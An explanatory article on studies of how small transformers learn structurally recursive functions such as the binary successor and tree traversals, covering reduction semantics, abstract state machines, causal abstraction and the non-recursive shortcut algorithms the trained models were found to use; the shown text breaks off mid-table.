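# How transformers learn to emulate structurally recursive functions, and the shortcut algorithms they reconstruct

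## Structurally recursive functions and the transformers trained on them

A structurally recursive function processes a data structure by calling itself only on smaller parts of that structure. Examples include adding one to a binary number and listing the contents of a tree. Each call receives a smaller input than the call that made it, so the recursion must stop. Such functions are common in programming, especially in proof assistants, which are software that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

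Transformers are the neural networks behind most current language models, and nothing in their design lets a procedure call itself. In *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on input-output pairs from two structurally recursive functions, then tried to work out what procedures the networks had learned. Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2024) extended the work and added pretrained language models in *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion*. Their networks often gave the right answers without using recursion, and some of the procedures they used instead fail on inputs that can be identified in advance.

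### Data built from constructors

An inductive datatype is a type of data defined by listing its constructors, the basic ways of building a value. Some constructors are base cases that stand alone, while others build a larger value from a smaller one of the same type.

Unary numbers are the simplest example. They have two constructors: `I`, which is the number one, and `S n`, which is the number after `n`. Four is `S (S (S I))`. A function on this type needs one rule per constructor, and addition looks like this:

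```
add I m     = S m
add (S p) m = S (add p m)
```

The second rule calls `add` again, but on `p`, which has one `S` fewer than the number that came in.

Unary notation needs a million symbols for a million. Positive binary numbers are far more compact and take three constructors. `01` is the number one, `X0 b` is twice `b`, and `X1 b` is twice `b` plus one. (In binary, doubling a number shifts its digits one place to the left. The comment beside `X1` in both papers' code has the shift going right, which is a slip.)

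| Number | Constructors | Ordinary binary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `01` | 1 |
| 2 | `X0 01` | 10 |
| 3 | `X1 01` | 11 |
| 4 | `X0 X0 01` | 100 |
| 5 | `X1 X0 01` | 101 |
| 6 | `X0 X1 01` | 110 |
| 7 | `X1 X1 01` | 111 |
| 11 | `X1 X1 X0 01` | 1011 |
| 12 | `X0 X0 X1 01` | 1100 |

The outermost constructor comes first and holds the least significant bit, so the constructors are in the opposite order from written digits. Zhang and colleagues call this the reverse order, and call the order with the most significant bit first the natural order. They trained separate networks on each.

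Binary trees need two constructors. `Leaf` is an empty tree. `Branch v l r` is a node that holds a value `v`, a left subtree `l` and a right subtree `r`. A tree with *a* at the root, *c* to its left and *t* to its right is

```
Branch a (Branch c Leaf Leaf) (Branch t Leaf Leaf)
```

The two tasks differ mostly because `Branch` contains two smaller trees, while `X0` and `X1` each contain one smaller number.

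### The successor function

The binary successor function, `s`, adds one to a positive binary number. It has a rule for each constructor:

```
s 01     = X0 01
s (X0 b) = X1 b
s (X1 b) = X0 (s b)
```

One becomes two. An even number ends in 0, so the function changes that 0 to 1 and leaves the rest alone. An odd number above one ends in 1; the function changes the 1 to 0 and carries, and the carry is a call to `s` on the remaining bits. Here is the successor of eleven, with one call to a row:

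| Call | The function receives | It writes | Then it |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | eleven, `X1 X1 X0 01` | `X0` | calls itself on five |
| second | five, `X1 X0 01` | `X0` | calls itself on two |
| third | two, `X0 01` | `X1 01` | stops |

The even rule applies at two, so the function makes no further calls. The written pieces, read from the top row down, make `X0 X0 X1 01`, which is twelve.

In natural order, the same computation takes `01 X0 X1 X1` to `01 X1 X0 X0`, or 1011 to 1100. The change of order creates a different problem for anything that writes its answer from left to right. In reverse order, the carry moves in the direction of writing, whereas in natural order, the early output tokens depend on the end of the input. For example, adding one changes the second digit of 1011 but not the second digit of 1010, though the two numbers differ only in their last digit.

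When a number is made entirely of ones, the recursion reaches the base case and the output is one token longer than the input. For example, seven, `X1 X1 01`, becomes eight, `X0 X0 X0 01`.

The successor also has a non-recursive description. In reverse order, the initial run of `X1`s becomes `X0`s, the `X0` after it becomes `X1`, and the rest is copied, with a separate case for when the run reaches `01`. This gives the same outputs as the three rules, and the training data contain only outputs.

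### Two ways to walk a tree

A traversal turns a tree into a list of its values. Preorder traversal puts a node's value before everything in its subtrees. Inorder traversal puts it between the left subtree and the right one. Both return the empty list, `[]`, for a `Leaf`. With `++` for joining lists, the rules for a branch are

```
preorder (Branch v l r) = [v] ++ preorder l ++ preorder r
inorder  (Branch v l r) = inorder l ++ [v] ++ inorder r
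```

On the three-node tree, preorder goes as follows:

```
[a] ++ preorder (Branch c Leaf Leaf) ++ preorder (Branch t Leaf Leaf)
  = [a] ++ ([c] ++ [] ++ []) ++ ([t] ++ [] ++ [])
  = [a, c, t]
```

And inorder:

```
inorder (Branch c Leaf Leaf) ++ [a] ++ inorder (Branch t Leaf Leaf)
  = ([] ++ [c] ++ []) ++ [a] ++ ([] ++ [t] ++ [])
  = [c, a, t]
```

Programming-language theory has a formal account of such line-by-line rewriting, in units called reduction steps, and the next section takes it up.

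A network that reads sequences cannot take a tree as input directly, so Zhang and colleagues write each tree as a string with brackets. Their code turns the example into `a ( c LEAF LEAF ) ( t LEAF LEAF )`. The values in this string are already in preorder, so deleting the brackets and the `LEAF` symbols gives the preorder traversal without using the tree's structure. Inorder traversal is harder because the root comes first in the string but must be output after the whole left subtree, however large that is.

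### Why these two tasks

Zhang and colleagues wanted tasks that require almost no prior knowledge but still have a meaningful recursive structure. The successor function makes at most one recursive call per step, so its calls form a single chain. A tree traversal makes two calls at every branch, which requires keeping track of the right subtree while finishing the left one. Ordinary programs do this with a stack, which stores unfinished calls. Traversals are also central to the search procedures that symbolic tools use on programs, games and proofs.

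The successor has a further claim, which comes from proof engineering. Suppose that a programmer has written a library of functions and proofs about unary numbers and now wants the faster binary ones. Proof repair is the automatic rewriting of such a library after a change of this sort, and the move from unary to binary is its classic test case. The trouble is that "the number after `n`" is a constructor of the unary type, while the binary type has no such constructor. Someone has to supply it as a program. With that program in hand, converting unary numbers takes two lines, a use of the successor that *Trocq* (2023), a paper on moving proofs between datatypes, also describes:

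```
toBinary I     = 01
toBinary (S n) = s (toBinary n)
```

According to Zhang and colleagues, no one can work out a general way to move functions and proofs between the two formats without finding something that behaves like `s`. Later theory supports this. Repair tools use a "configuration", which matches the constructors of the old type with operations on the new one. In *Proof Repair and (Co)algebra Equivalences* (2026), Plante, Paul and colleagues match the unary successor with a binary successor function. They also prove that, once the inductive structure of the old type is in place, every equivalence between two types corresponds to a configuration. Any exact matching of unary with binary numbers therefore comes with an operation that acts as the successor.

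A network that had mastered the successor function would have solved a necessary but small part of the proof-repair problem. In *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences*, Ringer, Porter and colleagues (2020) carried addition over from unary to binary automatically once they had set up the configuration, but they had to annotate the proofs about addition by hand. Some equations that hold by computation over unary numbers need a separate proof over binary ones. The whole process took about as long as manual repair.

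### The parts of a transformer

A transformer reads and writes tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary for the successor function is little more than `01`, `X0` and `X1`. The vocabulary for trees also includes node values, brackets and a symbol for leaves. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds a position code, a second vector that depends only on the token's position. Without position codes, the network would have almost no information about token order. The small models in both papers use sinusoidal codes, built from sine and cosine waves of different wavelengths.

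Information passes between positions by attention. From the vector at each position *i* the network computes three further vectors: a query *q*ᵢ, a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ. It then compares the query at *i* with the key at every position *j* and turns the results into weights:

*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ)

The weights are positive and sum to one. Position *i* receives the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ. (Most implementations also scale the dot products before computing the weights.) If one weight is close to one and the others are close to zero, position *i* in effect copies information from one other position. An attention map is a picture of these weights, and researchers often start with it when guessing what a network is doing.

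One set of these computations is called a head. Several heads run in parallel, each with its own learned parameters, so one may put its weight on brackets and another on node values. A layer consists of these heads and a small network that processes each position separately, and the output of each layer is the input to the next.

The small models that Zhang and colleagues analysed have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. For the successor function, the encoder and decoder each have two layers and two heads. The models use three kinds of attention. In encoder self-attention, input positions draw on one another. In decoder self-attention, the position being written draws on the output so far. In cross-attention, the decoder draws on the encoder's representation of the input. Many language models, including GPT-2, have only a decoder, which treats the input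 and its own output as one sequence. Zhang and colleagues also tried decoder-only and encoder-only models, which did worse on these tasks.

The model generates its output one token at a time. The decoder assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, greedy decoding appends the most likely one to the output, and the decoder runs again on the longer sequence until a special end token is chosen. This loop is the only repetition in the system. Each token takes one pass through the same two decoder layers, whether the successor function needs one recursive call or fifteen, and the model has no stack to store the remaining calls.

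### What the training pairs contain

Training begins with random parameters. The training procedure gives the network an input, such as `X1 X1 X0 01`, compares its predictions with the correct output, `X0 X0 X1 01`, and adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens a little more probable. It repeats this over many input-output pairs, up to 131,072 for the successor function.

The training data contain no definition of `s`. Zhang and colleagues use a distinction from logic between an extensional description of a function, which lists the output for each input, and an intensional one, which gives the rule. Training pairs are a partial extensional description. The test that decides when to make a recursive call is part of the rule, and it appears in neither the data nor the training objective.

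The training examples also leave out the intermediate calls. To find the successor of eleven, the function calls itself on five and then on two. The training set runs through the numbers from one upwards, so it contains the pairs for five and two, but only as separate examples. Nothing marks the answer for five as part of the answer for eleven, so the network would have to discover that connection.

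The training pairs also give no reason to prefer a simple program. A table with one entry per training example fits the data as well as the three rules do, and so does any procedure that is right on the training numbers and wrong elsewhere. Any preference the network has among these must come from its architecture and the training process.

The tokens have no prior meaning for a small network trained from scratch, so their names don't matter. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this by renaming the unary type `dinosaur` and its constructors `shampoo` and `pencil`, which leaves the rules for addition unchanged. Names do matter a lot for pretrained language models, which have seen binary numbers many times and may do well for that reason alone.

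### How symbolic program synthesis does it

Symbolic program synthesis starts from the same kind of evidence and looks for a program instead of adjusting parameters. Zhang and colleagues show by hand how one could recover the successor from six examples, the successors of one to six:

| Example | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| one to two | `01` | `X0 01` |
| two to three | `X0 01` | `X1 01` |
| three to four | `X1 01` | `X0 X0 01` |
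| four to five | `X0 X0 01` | `X1 X0 01` |
| five to six | `X1 X0 01` | `X0 X1 01` |
| six to seven | `X0 X1 01` | `X1 X1 01` |

One starts with a template that has a case for each constructor and a hole for each answer. The example for `01` fills its hole immediately. In the three examples whose input begins with `X0`, the output is the same as the input except that `X1` replaces the initial `X0`, which gives `s (X0 b) = X1 b`.

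In the `X1` case, both outputs begin with `X0`, but copying the rest of the input does not work. For three, the rest of the input is `01` and the rest of the output is `X0 01`; for five, they are `X0 01` and `X1 01`. Both pairs are already on the list, where they map one to two and two to three, so `s b` goes in the hole. This completes the definition without using the fact that the symbols stand for numbers.

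The symbolic method needs only six examples, against the transformer's hundred thousand, because its designers built in recursion and a preference for simplicity. Its template already assumes that the answer splits into cases by constructor and that a case may call the function on the smaller part. It also needs the preference for short programs, since a six-line lookup table would fit the examples just as well. *Type-Directed Synthesis of Products* (2015) says that its own search needs some notion of which result is best to avoid useless, overfitted programs. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how much a transformer could learn without recursion and simplicity built in.

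The six examples also include the answer to every recursive call, which older synthesis tools required. *Program Sketching with Live Bidirectional Evaluation* (Lubin, Collins and colleagues, 2019) introduced Smyth, a tool that removed this requirement. Smyth tries expressions in order of size, splits the problem into cases when no small expression fits, and runs its unfinished programs to determine what the missing parts must return. Given 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 0 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3, it recovers the recursive definition of addition on unary numbers that include zero, even though checking that definition involves sums missing from the examples, such as 1 + 0. Smyth solved 38 of 43 benchmark tasks, with about two thirds as many expert-chosen examples as its predecessor needed.

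Such tools can also find tree traversals. *Program Synthesis Using Example Propagation* (2022) reports a synthesizer that finds both preorder and inorder. It finds preorder faster than inorder when the paper's main technique is switched on, but slower when it is off, so neither traversal is consistently harder. A program that works on the tree itself cannot use the shortcut that the bracketed string offers for preorder.

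Language models have largely caught up with symbolic tools at writing recursive programs, although both papers by Zhang and colleagues present structural recursion as an area where symbolic tools lead neural ones. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) set 42 tasks on lists, trees and similar structures, and supplied partial programs and logical properties along with examples. A symbolic tool and GPT-5 solved 41 each, GPT-5 with a single attempt per task. Qwen, a much smaller open model, solved 39 with repeated attempts. These models had been trained on a great deal of code, and their task was to write a function's definition. The small transformers in the central studies instead have to produce the function's outputs token by token, so any recursion would have to take place inside the network.

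## What it means for a network to emulate a recursive function

Suppose that a small transformer gives the right successor for nearly every number in a test. It is natural to say that the network has learned the function, but that could mean any of four things:

- It is right on inputs like those in its training data.
- It is right on every input up to some fixed length.
- It is right on every input, however long.
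- It computes its answers by recursion.

A network emulates a function if it gives the same outputs as the function, whatever procedure it uses. It can therefore emulate the successor function without recursion. Whether it uses recursion depends on how it computes those outputs.

Test accuracy mostly measures performance on typical inputs. Zhang and colleagues use a strict standard, counting an answer as right only if every token matches, but average accuracy can still be high when a network fails on a whole class of inputs. Half of all numbers are even and need one call, a quarter need two, an eighth need three, and so on, so deep recursion is rare. Their largest training set runs from 1 to 131,072, and only 17 of those numbers are all ones in binary, so a network that got all 17 wrong would still score 99.99%.

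A computer can easily test a network on every number up to 17 bits. Zhang and colleagues' random test set included numbers as long as 41 bits. There are about a trillion 41-bit numbers, so at such lengths the researchers had to rely on samples and on cases they already suspected the network would get wrong. Testing cannot show that a network is right at every length. That requires a proof based on a description of what the network does.

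### Extension and intension

The training pairs are only part of the successor function's extension (its complete table of inputs and outputs), and they don't determine the rest. For example, a function that adds one to every number up to 131,072 and returns 1 for anything larger also matches every training pair.

Even the complete infinite table of a function's inputs and outputs would not determine the intension, the procedure that produces the table. In *Sequential Abstract State Machines Capture Sequential Algorithms*, Gurevich (2000) notes that Church and Turing gave exact definitions of a computable function but not of an algorithm, and that "there is more to an algorithm than the function it computes."

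To say whether a network uses "the same procedure" as the recursive definition, we first have to decide which differences matter. Gurevich treats two algorithms as equivalent only if they have the same states, the same starting states and the same change at each step. By that standard, setting *x* to 1 and then *y* to 2 is a different algorithm from setting *y* first. Gurevich accepts that a coarser standard may suit other purposes. Zhang and colleagues use two descriptions of what a program does, one for the computation they want and one for what the network does instead.

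### Evaluating a call step by step

The first description comes from programming-language theory. It treats a computation as the repeated rewriting of an expression, using three rules with Greek names. Delta replaces a function's name with its definition, beta applies the definition to its argument, and iota chooses the matching case. Here they are at work on the successor of three:

```
start            s (X1 01)

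delta (unfold)   (fun n => match n with
                           | 01   => X0 01
                           | X0 b => X1 b
                           | X1 b => X0 (s b)) (X1 01)

beta (apply)     match X1 01 with
                 | 01   => X0 01
                 | X0 b => X1 b
                 | X1 b => X0 (s b)

iota (choose)    X0 (s 01)
```

Zhang and colleagues group the three rules into one reduction step. A second step turns `s 01` into `X0 01`, which makes the whole expression `X0 X0 01`, or four. Nothing is left to rewrite, so four is the answer. Rewriting the parts in a different order gives the same result.

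A network might learn the whole computation, from call to answer, or only a single step of it. If it fails at the whole computation, we can test whether it can do one step, or two in a row. A later section describes networks trained on these smaller tasks.

For the successor, a reduction step is also a simple replacement in a string. With `S` as a marker for the pending call, the rules are

```
S X0  becomes  X1
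S X1  becomes  X0 S
S 01  becomes  X0 01
```

and seven becomes eight like this:

```
S X1 X1 01
X0 S X1 01
X0 X0 S 01
X0 X0 X0 01
```

The marker moves right until it disappears. A loop that pushed the marker along the string would produce the same four lines. When a call to `s` finishes, its caller has no work left, because its `X0` is already in place. The reductions alone therefore cannot distinguish recursion from a loop on this task. Inorder traversal differs because a caller still has work to do after its first call returns.

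### Rules acting on a state

A trained transformer has no expression to rewrite, so Zhang and colleagues describe its actual behaviour with abstract state machines, which Gurevich designed to represent any algorithm at the algorithm's own level of detail. A Turing machine can carry out any algorithm, but it handles one symbol at a time, so a short recursive definition becomes a long program in which the recursion is hard to see.

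The state of an abstract state machine contains everything relevant to the computation at a given moment. Its program is a finite list of rules of the form "if this condition holds, make this update", and at each step all the rules whose conditions hold take effect simultaneously. Gurevich proved that for every sequential algorithm, meaning one that satisfies three general postulates, there is an abstract state machine that matches it step for step.

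One decoding step of a transformer fits the format easily. The state consists of the input tokens and the output so far, and the update appends the token that greedy decoding selects. This description has a single rule that treats the whole network as one function, so it doesn't explain how the network chose the token.

A more useful description would replace that function with readable conditions. For the successor in reverse order, one could write two rules by hand:

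- If every input token before the current position is `X1`, write the opposite of the current token.
- Otherwise, copy the current token.

Suppose the input is eleven, `X1 X1 X0 01`, and the output so far is `X0 X0`. At the third position, both earlier input tokens are `X1`, so the rule for opposites applies. The third input token is `X0`, so the update appends `X1`. At the fourth position, one of the earlier input tokens is `X0`, so the machine copies `01`. (A full version also needs rules for reaching `01` after only `X1`s, and for the end token.) These rules are an illustration, and the next section covers the rules that trained networks follow.

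Under Gurevich's postulates, a sequential algorithm may inspect only a bounded number of things in one step. Checking a whole graph for isolated points in one step breaks this restriction, even if the result is a single yes or no. So does checking whether every input token before the current position is `X1`, and so does attention, which draws on every position however long the input is. One can get round the restriction by treating such an operation as a primitive, which the machine performs in one step without further explanation. Gurevich allows this for matrix multiplication, and Zhang and colleagues do it for attention. The result is a legitimate abstract state machine, but it leaves its primitives unexplained, and these may include the part that a reader most wanted to understand.

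### When the caller waits

The basic machines have no calls, and the logician Moschovakis objected that recursive algorithms such as mergesort fell outside Gurevich's theory. Blass and Gurevich replied that machines with many interacting agents already covered them. The computer scientist Vardi thought the argument was about whether one prefers functional or imperative programming.

Börger and Schewe (2020), in *A Behavioural Theory of Recursive Algorithms*, agree with Moschovakis that recursive algorithms need a separate theory. The many-agent answer is far too broad, because agents in general can interfere with one another in ways that recursive calls cannot. Börger and Schewe's definition adds a call step to Gurevich's account. The caller starts a fresh copy of each algorithm it calls and gives each copy an input that alone determines its initial state. The copies run separately, and the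 caller waits for all of them to finish before reading their outputs.

Under this definition, the three calls that compute the successor of eleven are three copies of `s`, each waiting for the next to finish. A tree traversal starts two copies at each branch.

Under this definition, a network computes by recursion only if it applies the same procedure to successively smaller parts of the input, keeps those computations separate, and stores each caller's unfinished work until the results come back. Zhang and colleagues did not expect to recover all of this from a trained network, so they proposed looking for something weaker that any recursive procedure must have, a condition inside the network that determines whether to make another call.

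### An exact shortcut

The hand-written rules above amount to a formula. Number the bits of the input from the least significant, *x*₀, *x*₁ and so on. Then output bit *i* is

*y*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ ⊕ (*x*₀ ∧ *x*₁ ∧ … ∧ *x*ᵢ₋₁)

where ∧ is AND, which gives 1 if everything it joins is 1, and ⊕ is XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two sides is 1. For bit 0 there are no lower bits, and the AND counts as 1. If every input bit is 1, the output also gets a new leading 1.

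For eleven, or 1011:

| Bit | Input | AND of lower bits | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The output, read from the bottom up, is 1100, which is twelve. For seven, which is 111, the AND is 1 at all three positions, so each output bit is 0, and the new leading 1 makes 1000, which is eight.

The formula is exact at every length. Adding one changes a bit only if a carry reaches it, and a carry reaches bit *i* only if all the lower bits are 1. In the recursive definition, the same AND determines whether the function calls itself on the part of the number that starts at bit *i*. The formula determines how far the recursion would go without performing it, and all the output bits could be computed at the same time.

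A shortcut is a procedure that gets a function's outputs without carrying out its recursion step by step. Some shortcuts fail on some inputs, but this one is always correct, as is deleting the brackets and `LEAF` symbols to get a preorder traversal. The word often suggests a procedure that will eventually fail, and Zhang and colleagues tend to use it that way. They conclude that their trained models "learn programs that are non-recursive and thus fall for edge cases". The models do fail on edge cases, but a non-recursive program can be correct on every input, so blaming the failures on the lack of recursion requires an argument about the particular program.

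Zhang and colleagues also describe two transformers that one could build by hand, which show that correct outputs don't reveal how a network computes them. In the first, each layer carries out one reduction step, so *D* layers can handle a recursion depth of *D*. The second finds the run of `X1`s and works out directly where the new `X1` belongs, without producing the recursion's intermediate strings. Both are right up to a fixed length and wrong or undefined beyond it. The first network does produce the intermediate strings, but no call is suspended until another returns, so whether it counts as recursive depends on how strictly one takes Börger and Schewe's definition.

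### Does a wrong answer rule out recursion?

It is tempting to argue from a network's mistakes to its procedure:

1. The network gives a wrong answer on some input.
2. Anything that computes the function by recursion gives the right answer on every input.
3. So the network does not compute the function by recursion.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and testing can show that the network gives wrong answers, but the premise that recursion guarantees correct answers is weak.

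Real programs have limited memory, so a recursive program can have the right procedure and still fail on some inputs. Suppose a computer runs the three rules for the successor but has room for only ten calls. It will be right on every 10-bit number and fail on the 11-bit number made entirely of ones, which needs eleven calls. This failure is a stack overflow, and the program is still recursive.

A program can also be recursive but incorrect. Changing the base case from `s 01 = X0 01` to `s 01 = 01`, while keeping the other two rules, gives a function that is wrong on exactly the numbers whose binary digits are all ones. For example, it turns seven into `X0 X0 01`, which has one `X0` too few.

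| Procedure | Errors on 1 to 131,072 | Right at every length? | Recursive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of all the training pairs | 0 | no | no |
| XOR-AND formula | 0 | yes | no |
| The three rules, unlimited memory | 0 | yes | yes |
| The three rules, room for ten calls | 127 | no | yes |
| The three rules with the faulty base case | 17 | no | yes |

The pattern of errors is better evidence of whether a procedure is recursive than the number of errors, which cannot settle the question even when it is zero. A recursive procedure with room for only ten calls fails on numbers that need more than ten, whatever their length. Seven and eleven both need three calls, so a network that gets eleven right and seven wrong has not simply run out of room. Zhang and colleagues found that their models fail near the greatest depth possible for each length, especially in natural order, which a fixed limit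 on depth does not explain.

A faulty base case is harder to rule out as the explanation. In natural order, at one learning rate, 91% of the failures came from a single missing `X0`, which is the error a faulty base case would produce. Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to a non-recursive procedure that relies on positions. They may well be right, but the wrong answers fit both explanations, so their case has to rest on experiments that interfere with the network while it runs.

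A network may also follow the right procedure imprecisely. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that almost implements a simple algorithm but slips on one input. Strictly, it implements a messier algorithm that includes the slip. The simple one may still be the better explanation, because it predicts more, or because the larger system treats the slip as an error and tends to correct it. This is a reasonable way to describe mistakes, but it lets someone who says that a network computes by recursion "apart from a few slips" explain away any failure. Such a claim therefore needs evidence for the recursion that does not come from the outputs.

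Zhang and colleagues became more confident between their two papers. In 2023, they concluded that the model did not show explicit evidence of a recursive algorithm, and in 2024, based on much the same experiments, they called the learned algorithm "decidedly non-recursive". Failing to find a recursive algorithm is weaker evidence against recursion than finding a different algorithm.

### Can such a description be wrong?

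Zhang and colleagues hold that all mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the procedure inside a trained network, involves working with an abstract state machine. This is almost inevitable, because by Gurevich's theorem every sequential algorithm has such a machine. No experiment on a sequential algorithm could therefore show that it lacks one, so we learn little about any particular network from the claim.

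Some explanations are true of every network but don't help us understand any of them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a complete record of a network's arithmetic on one input. The record proves that the input leads to the output, but it is far too long and detailed to explain why.

Philosophers have a similar worry about computation in general. On an early view, a physical system implements a program if one can match its states with the program's so that the transitions agree. Putnam and Searle argued that this condition is far too easy to satisfy, because with enough freedom in the matching, almost anything implements almost any program.

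Geiger and colleagues answer with a stricter requirement, causal abstraction, under which network and algorithm must also agree about what would happen if someone interfered. Let *L* be the network and *H* the proposed algorithm. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a second map ω translates interventions. Then for every permitted intervention *i*,

τ(Run(*L* after *i*)) = Run(*H* after ω(*i*))

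Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as making the matching change in the algorithm and running that. This condition requires specifying which intermediate quantities the algorithm contains and how they affect one another, so a list of outputs, or a definition that determines only those outputs, is not enough.

This can distinguish procedures that agree on every input. With eleven as the input again, we could switch off the carry into bit 1 during the computation. In the recursive procedure, that cancels the second call, so the function copies everything above bit 0 and outputs 1010, or ten. In the XOR-AND formula, each bit has its own AND, computed directly from the input, so switching off the AND for bit 1 changes only that bit, and the output is 1110, or fourteen.

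The test's value depends on the translation, τ, between network and algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if τ can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm matches any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. They also trained flexible translations on untrained language models with random parameters, using the task of picking the right name to complete a sentence. The match with a proposed algorithm reached 100%. When they restricted the translation to linear maps, which can rotate the network's internal vectors but not bend them, only a fully trained model came close to a perfect match.

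Their proof shows that a perfect translation exists, but not that one can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. A researcher can therefore still find that a proposed algorithm is wrong by fixing the kind of translation in advance and then checking the translation on inputs not used to choose it. For the successor function, getting fourteen where the recursive account requires ten would count against recursion only if the researcher had decided beforehand which part of the network represents the carry.

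## The algorithms learned for adding one to a binary number

Zhang and colleagues used attention maps to guess the procedure a successor model follows, without deciding in advance which part of the model should represent the carry. They then changed the decoder's output partway through generation and observed how the model continued. From this they reconstructed one algorithm for each digit order. Neither algorithm contains a recursive call, and both turn 1011 into 1100.

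### Training on every number up to *n*

The successor models are tiny, with a two-layer encoder, a two-layer decoder, and a vector of 128 numbers to represent each position. Zhang and colleagues trained them on the numbers from 1 to *n* and varied *n* to see how much data the task requires. The largest *n*, 131,072, covers every number of 17 bits or fewer, plus the first 18-bit number. The models get almost every answer exactly right on their training data.

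Numbers longer than these are difficult for the model because its training included neither so many digits nor the position codes for the extra ones. A sinusoidal code exists for every position, but a network trained only on positions 1 to 18 has had no chance to learn how to use the code for position 30.

To remove the second difficulty, Zhang and colleagues added a random amount of padding to each input, an idea they took from earlier work. With three padding tokens in front, 1011 takes up positions 4 to 7:

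```
position   1    2    3    4    5    6    7
token      pad  pad  pad  01   X0   X1   X1
```

With thirty padding tokens, the number would take up positions 31 to 34. The model has to output the padding as well as the digits. Over many examples, it is trained on digits at late positions as well as early ones, so unfamiliar position codes are a less likely cause if it then fails on a long number.

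Because of padding, the model also has to learn to find where the digits begin and end in each input. The second digit of a number may be at position 2 or position 32, so a rule tied to one position would not work.

### Why the models have an encoder and a decoder

Zhang and colleagues chose the architecture with a preliminary experiment on a different task, reversing a string. They trained three small transformers on strings of 10 to 37 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 50. One model had a two-layer encoder and a two-layer decoder, one had only a four-layer encoder, and one had only a four-layer decoder. All three were perfect on strings of the training lengths. On longer strings, the encoder-decoder remained the most accurate, while the accuracy of the other two fell quickly. Four-layer encoder-only and decoder-only models also did worse than the encoder-decoder on the successor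 function in natural order.

Without the padding, the model in the same experiment struggled on longer strings. It also failed in a fixed-length set-up with learnable tokens, even though training had covered all the position codes, so having seen a code before is evidently not enough.

This is a reasonable way to pick a model to study, but string reversal favors architectures that are good at looking things up by position, because the position of the symbol to write at each step depends only on the current position and the length of the string. The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues found for natural order also works by looking things up by position. They did not reconstruct what the decoder-only models had learned, and those models may well add one by a different procedure.

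### Recursion heads

The first evidence came from attention maps, which showed that one head in the last decoder layer behaved differently on the part of the output that the recursion would rewrite. Zhang and colleagues call this a recursion head. It appears in both digit orders but attends to different things in each.

Adding one to 1011 gives `01 X1 X0 X0` in natural order. The recursion head attends to the last token before the digits turn from `X1` to `X0`, here the `X1` in second place, and keeps most of its attention there until the end of the sequence. In reverse order the answer is `X0 X0 X1 01`, and the head attends to any `X1` the model has already written. There is none until the model writes the fourth token, when the `X1` in third place marks the boundary between the digits that had to change and the digits that stay the same.

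The name is a little misleading, because a head that marks the boundary between the digits that change and those that don't isn't evidence of recursive calls. Any procedure for adding one, recursive or not, has to find that boundary. Neither paper reports switching the head off in a successor model, a test that would have shown how much the output depends on it.

The encoder's self-attention pattern is simpler. Tokens attend to others of the same kind, `X1` to `X1` and `X0` to `X0`. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this helps the encoder distinguish the cases of the function.

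Researchers found nothing interesting in the cross-attention maps, but cross-attention must carry important information, because it is the decoder's only source of information about the input and the decoder needs that information to place the boundary. Attention maps don't show what the vectors at each position contain, so a map can look uninteresting even when those vectors hold what the decoder needs.

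For natural order, Zhang and colleagues' t-SNE plots also support this. t-SNE plots long vectors as points in two dimensions, keeping similar vectors close together where possible. In the encoder's output, the digits that the carry changes form groups separate from the rest. In the first decoder layer, before cross-attention, the points group by symbol. After cross-attention, according to Zhang and colleagues, the decoder has information about where the recursion starts and where the sequence ends.

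### Changing tokens and position codes in natural order

Attention maps and scatter plots only show correlations. To find out what the output depends on, Zhang and colleagues used perturbations, changing a token or its position code during generation and then letting the model continue. The 2024 version describes this using abstract state machines. If changing part of the state makes a different rule apply at the next step, that part belongs in the conditions of the rules.

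In natural order, the model still recovered the rest of the sequence when Zhang and colleagues randomly inserted, removed or flipped tokens in the partial output. For example, if the model has written `01 X1` for the input 1011 and someone changes the `X1` to `X0`, this finding implies that the model will still write `X0 X0` next.

Changing the position codes had a large effect. When the researchers moved the code of the bit just before the rewritten part to a random location, the model began the ending at the next step, with an `X1` followed by `X0`s. The number 1000011 illustrates what this means. Its successor is 1000100, and the last digit before the rewritten part is the fourth. If the second digit gets the fourth digit's position code, the ending should begin at the third:

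```
input              01 X0 X0 X0 X0 X1 X1
normal output      01 X0 X0 X0 X1 X0 X0
after the change   01 X0 X1 X0 X0 X0 X0
```

Another change gave a token in the middle of the output the code that belongs just before the end, and the model immediately produced its end token.

The natural-order model responded to the position codes and not to the changed tokens. A procedure that inspected the digits already written would have done the reverse. Zhang and colleagues take this as a hint of "a non-recursive, position-based logic".

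Some dependence on position was expected, however, because in natural order the digits written so far are a copy of the start of the input and don't indicate where the carry will stop. The decoder must therefore get this boundary from the input before reaching it. The experiment shows that the decoder uses the boundary's position, but not how the encoder found it.

### Planting an X1 in reverse order

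The reverse-order model inspects what it has written. Zhang and colleagues showed this by replacing each `X0` in the rewritten part of the output, except the last, with `X1`.

Take 10111, or twenty-three, which is `X1 X1 X1 X0 01` in reverse order. The correct output is `X0 X0 X0 X1 01`. Suppose the model has written `X0 X0`, and the experimenter changes the second token to `X1`. The continuation depends on the procedure:

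| Procedure | Output after the change | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the input once an `X1` has appeared | `X0 X1 X1 X0 01` | 22 |
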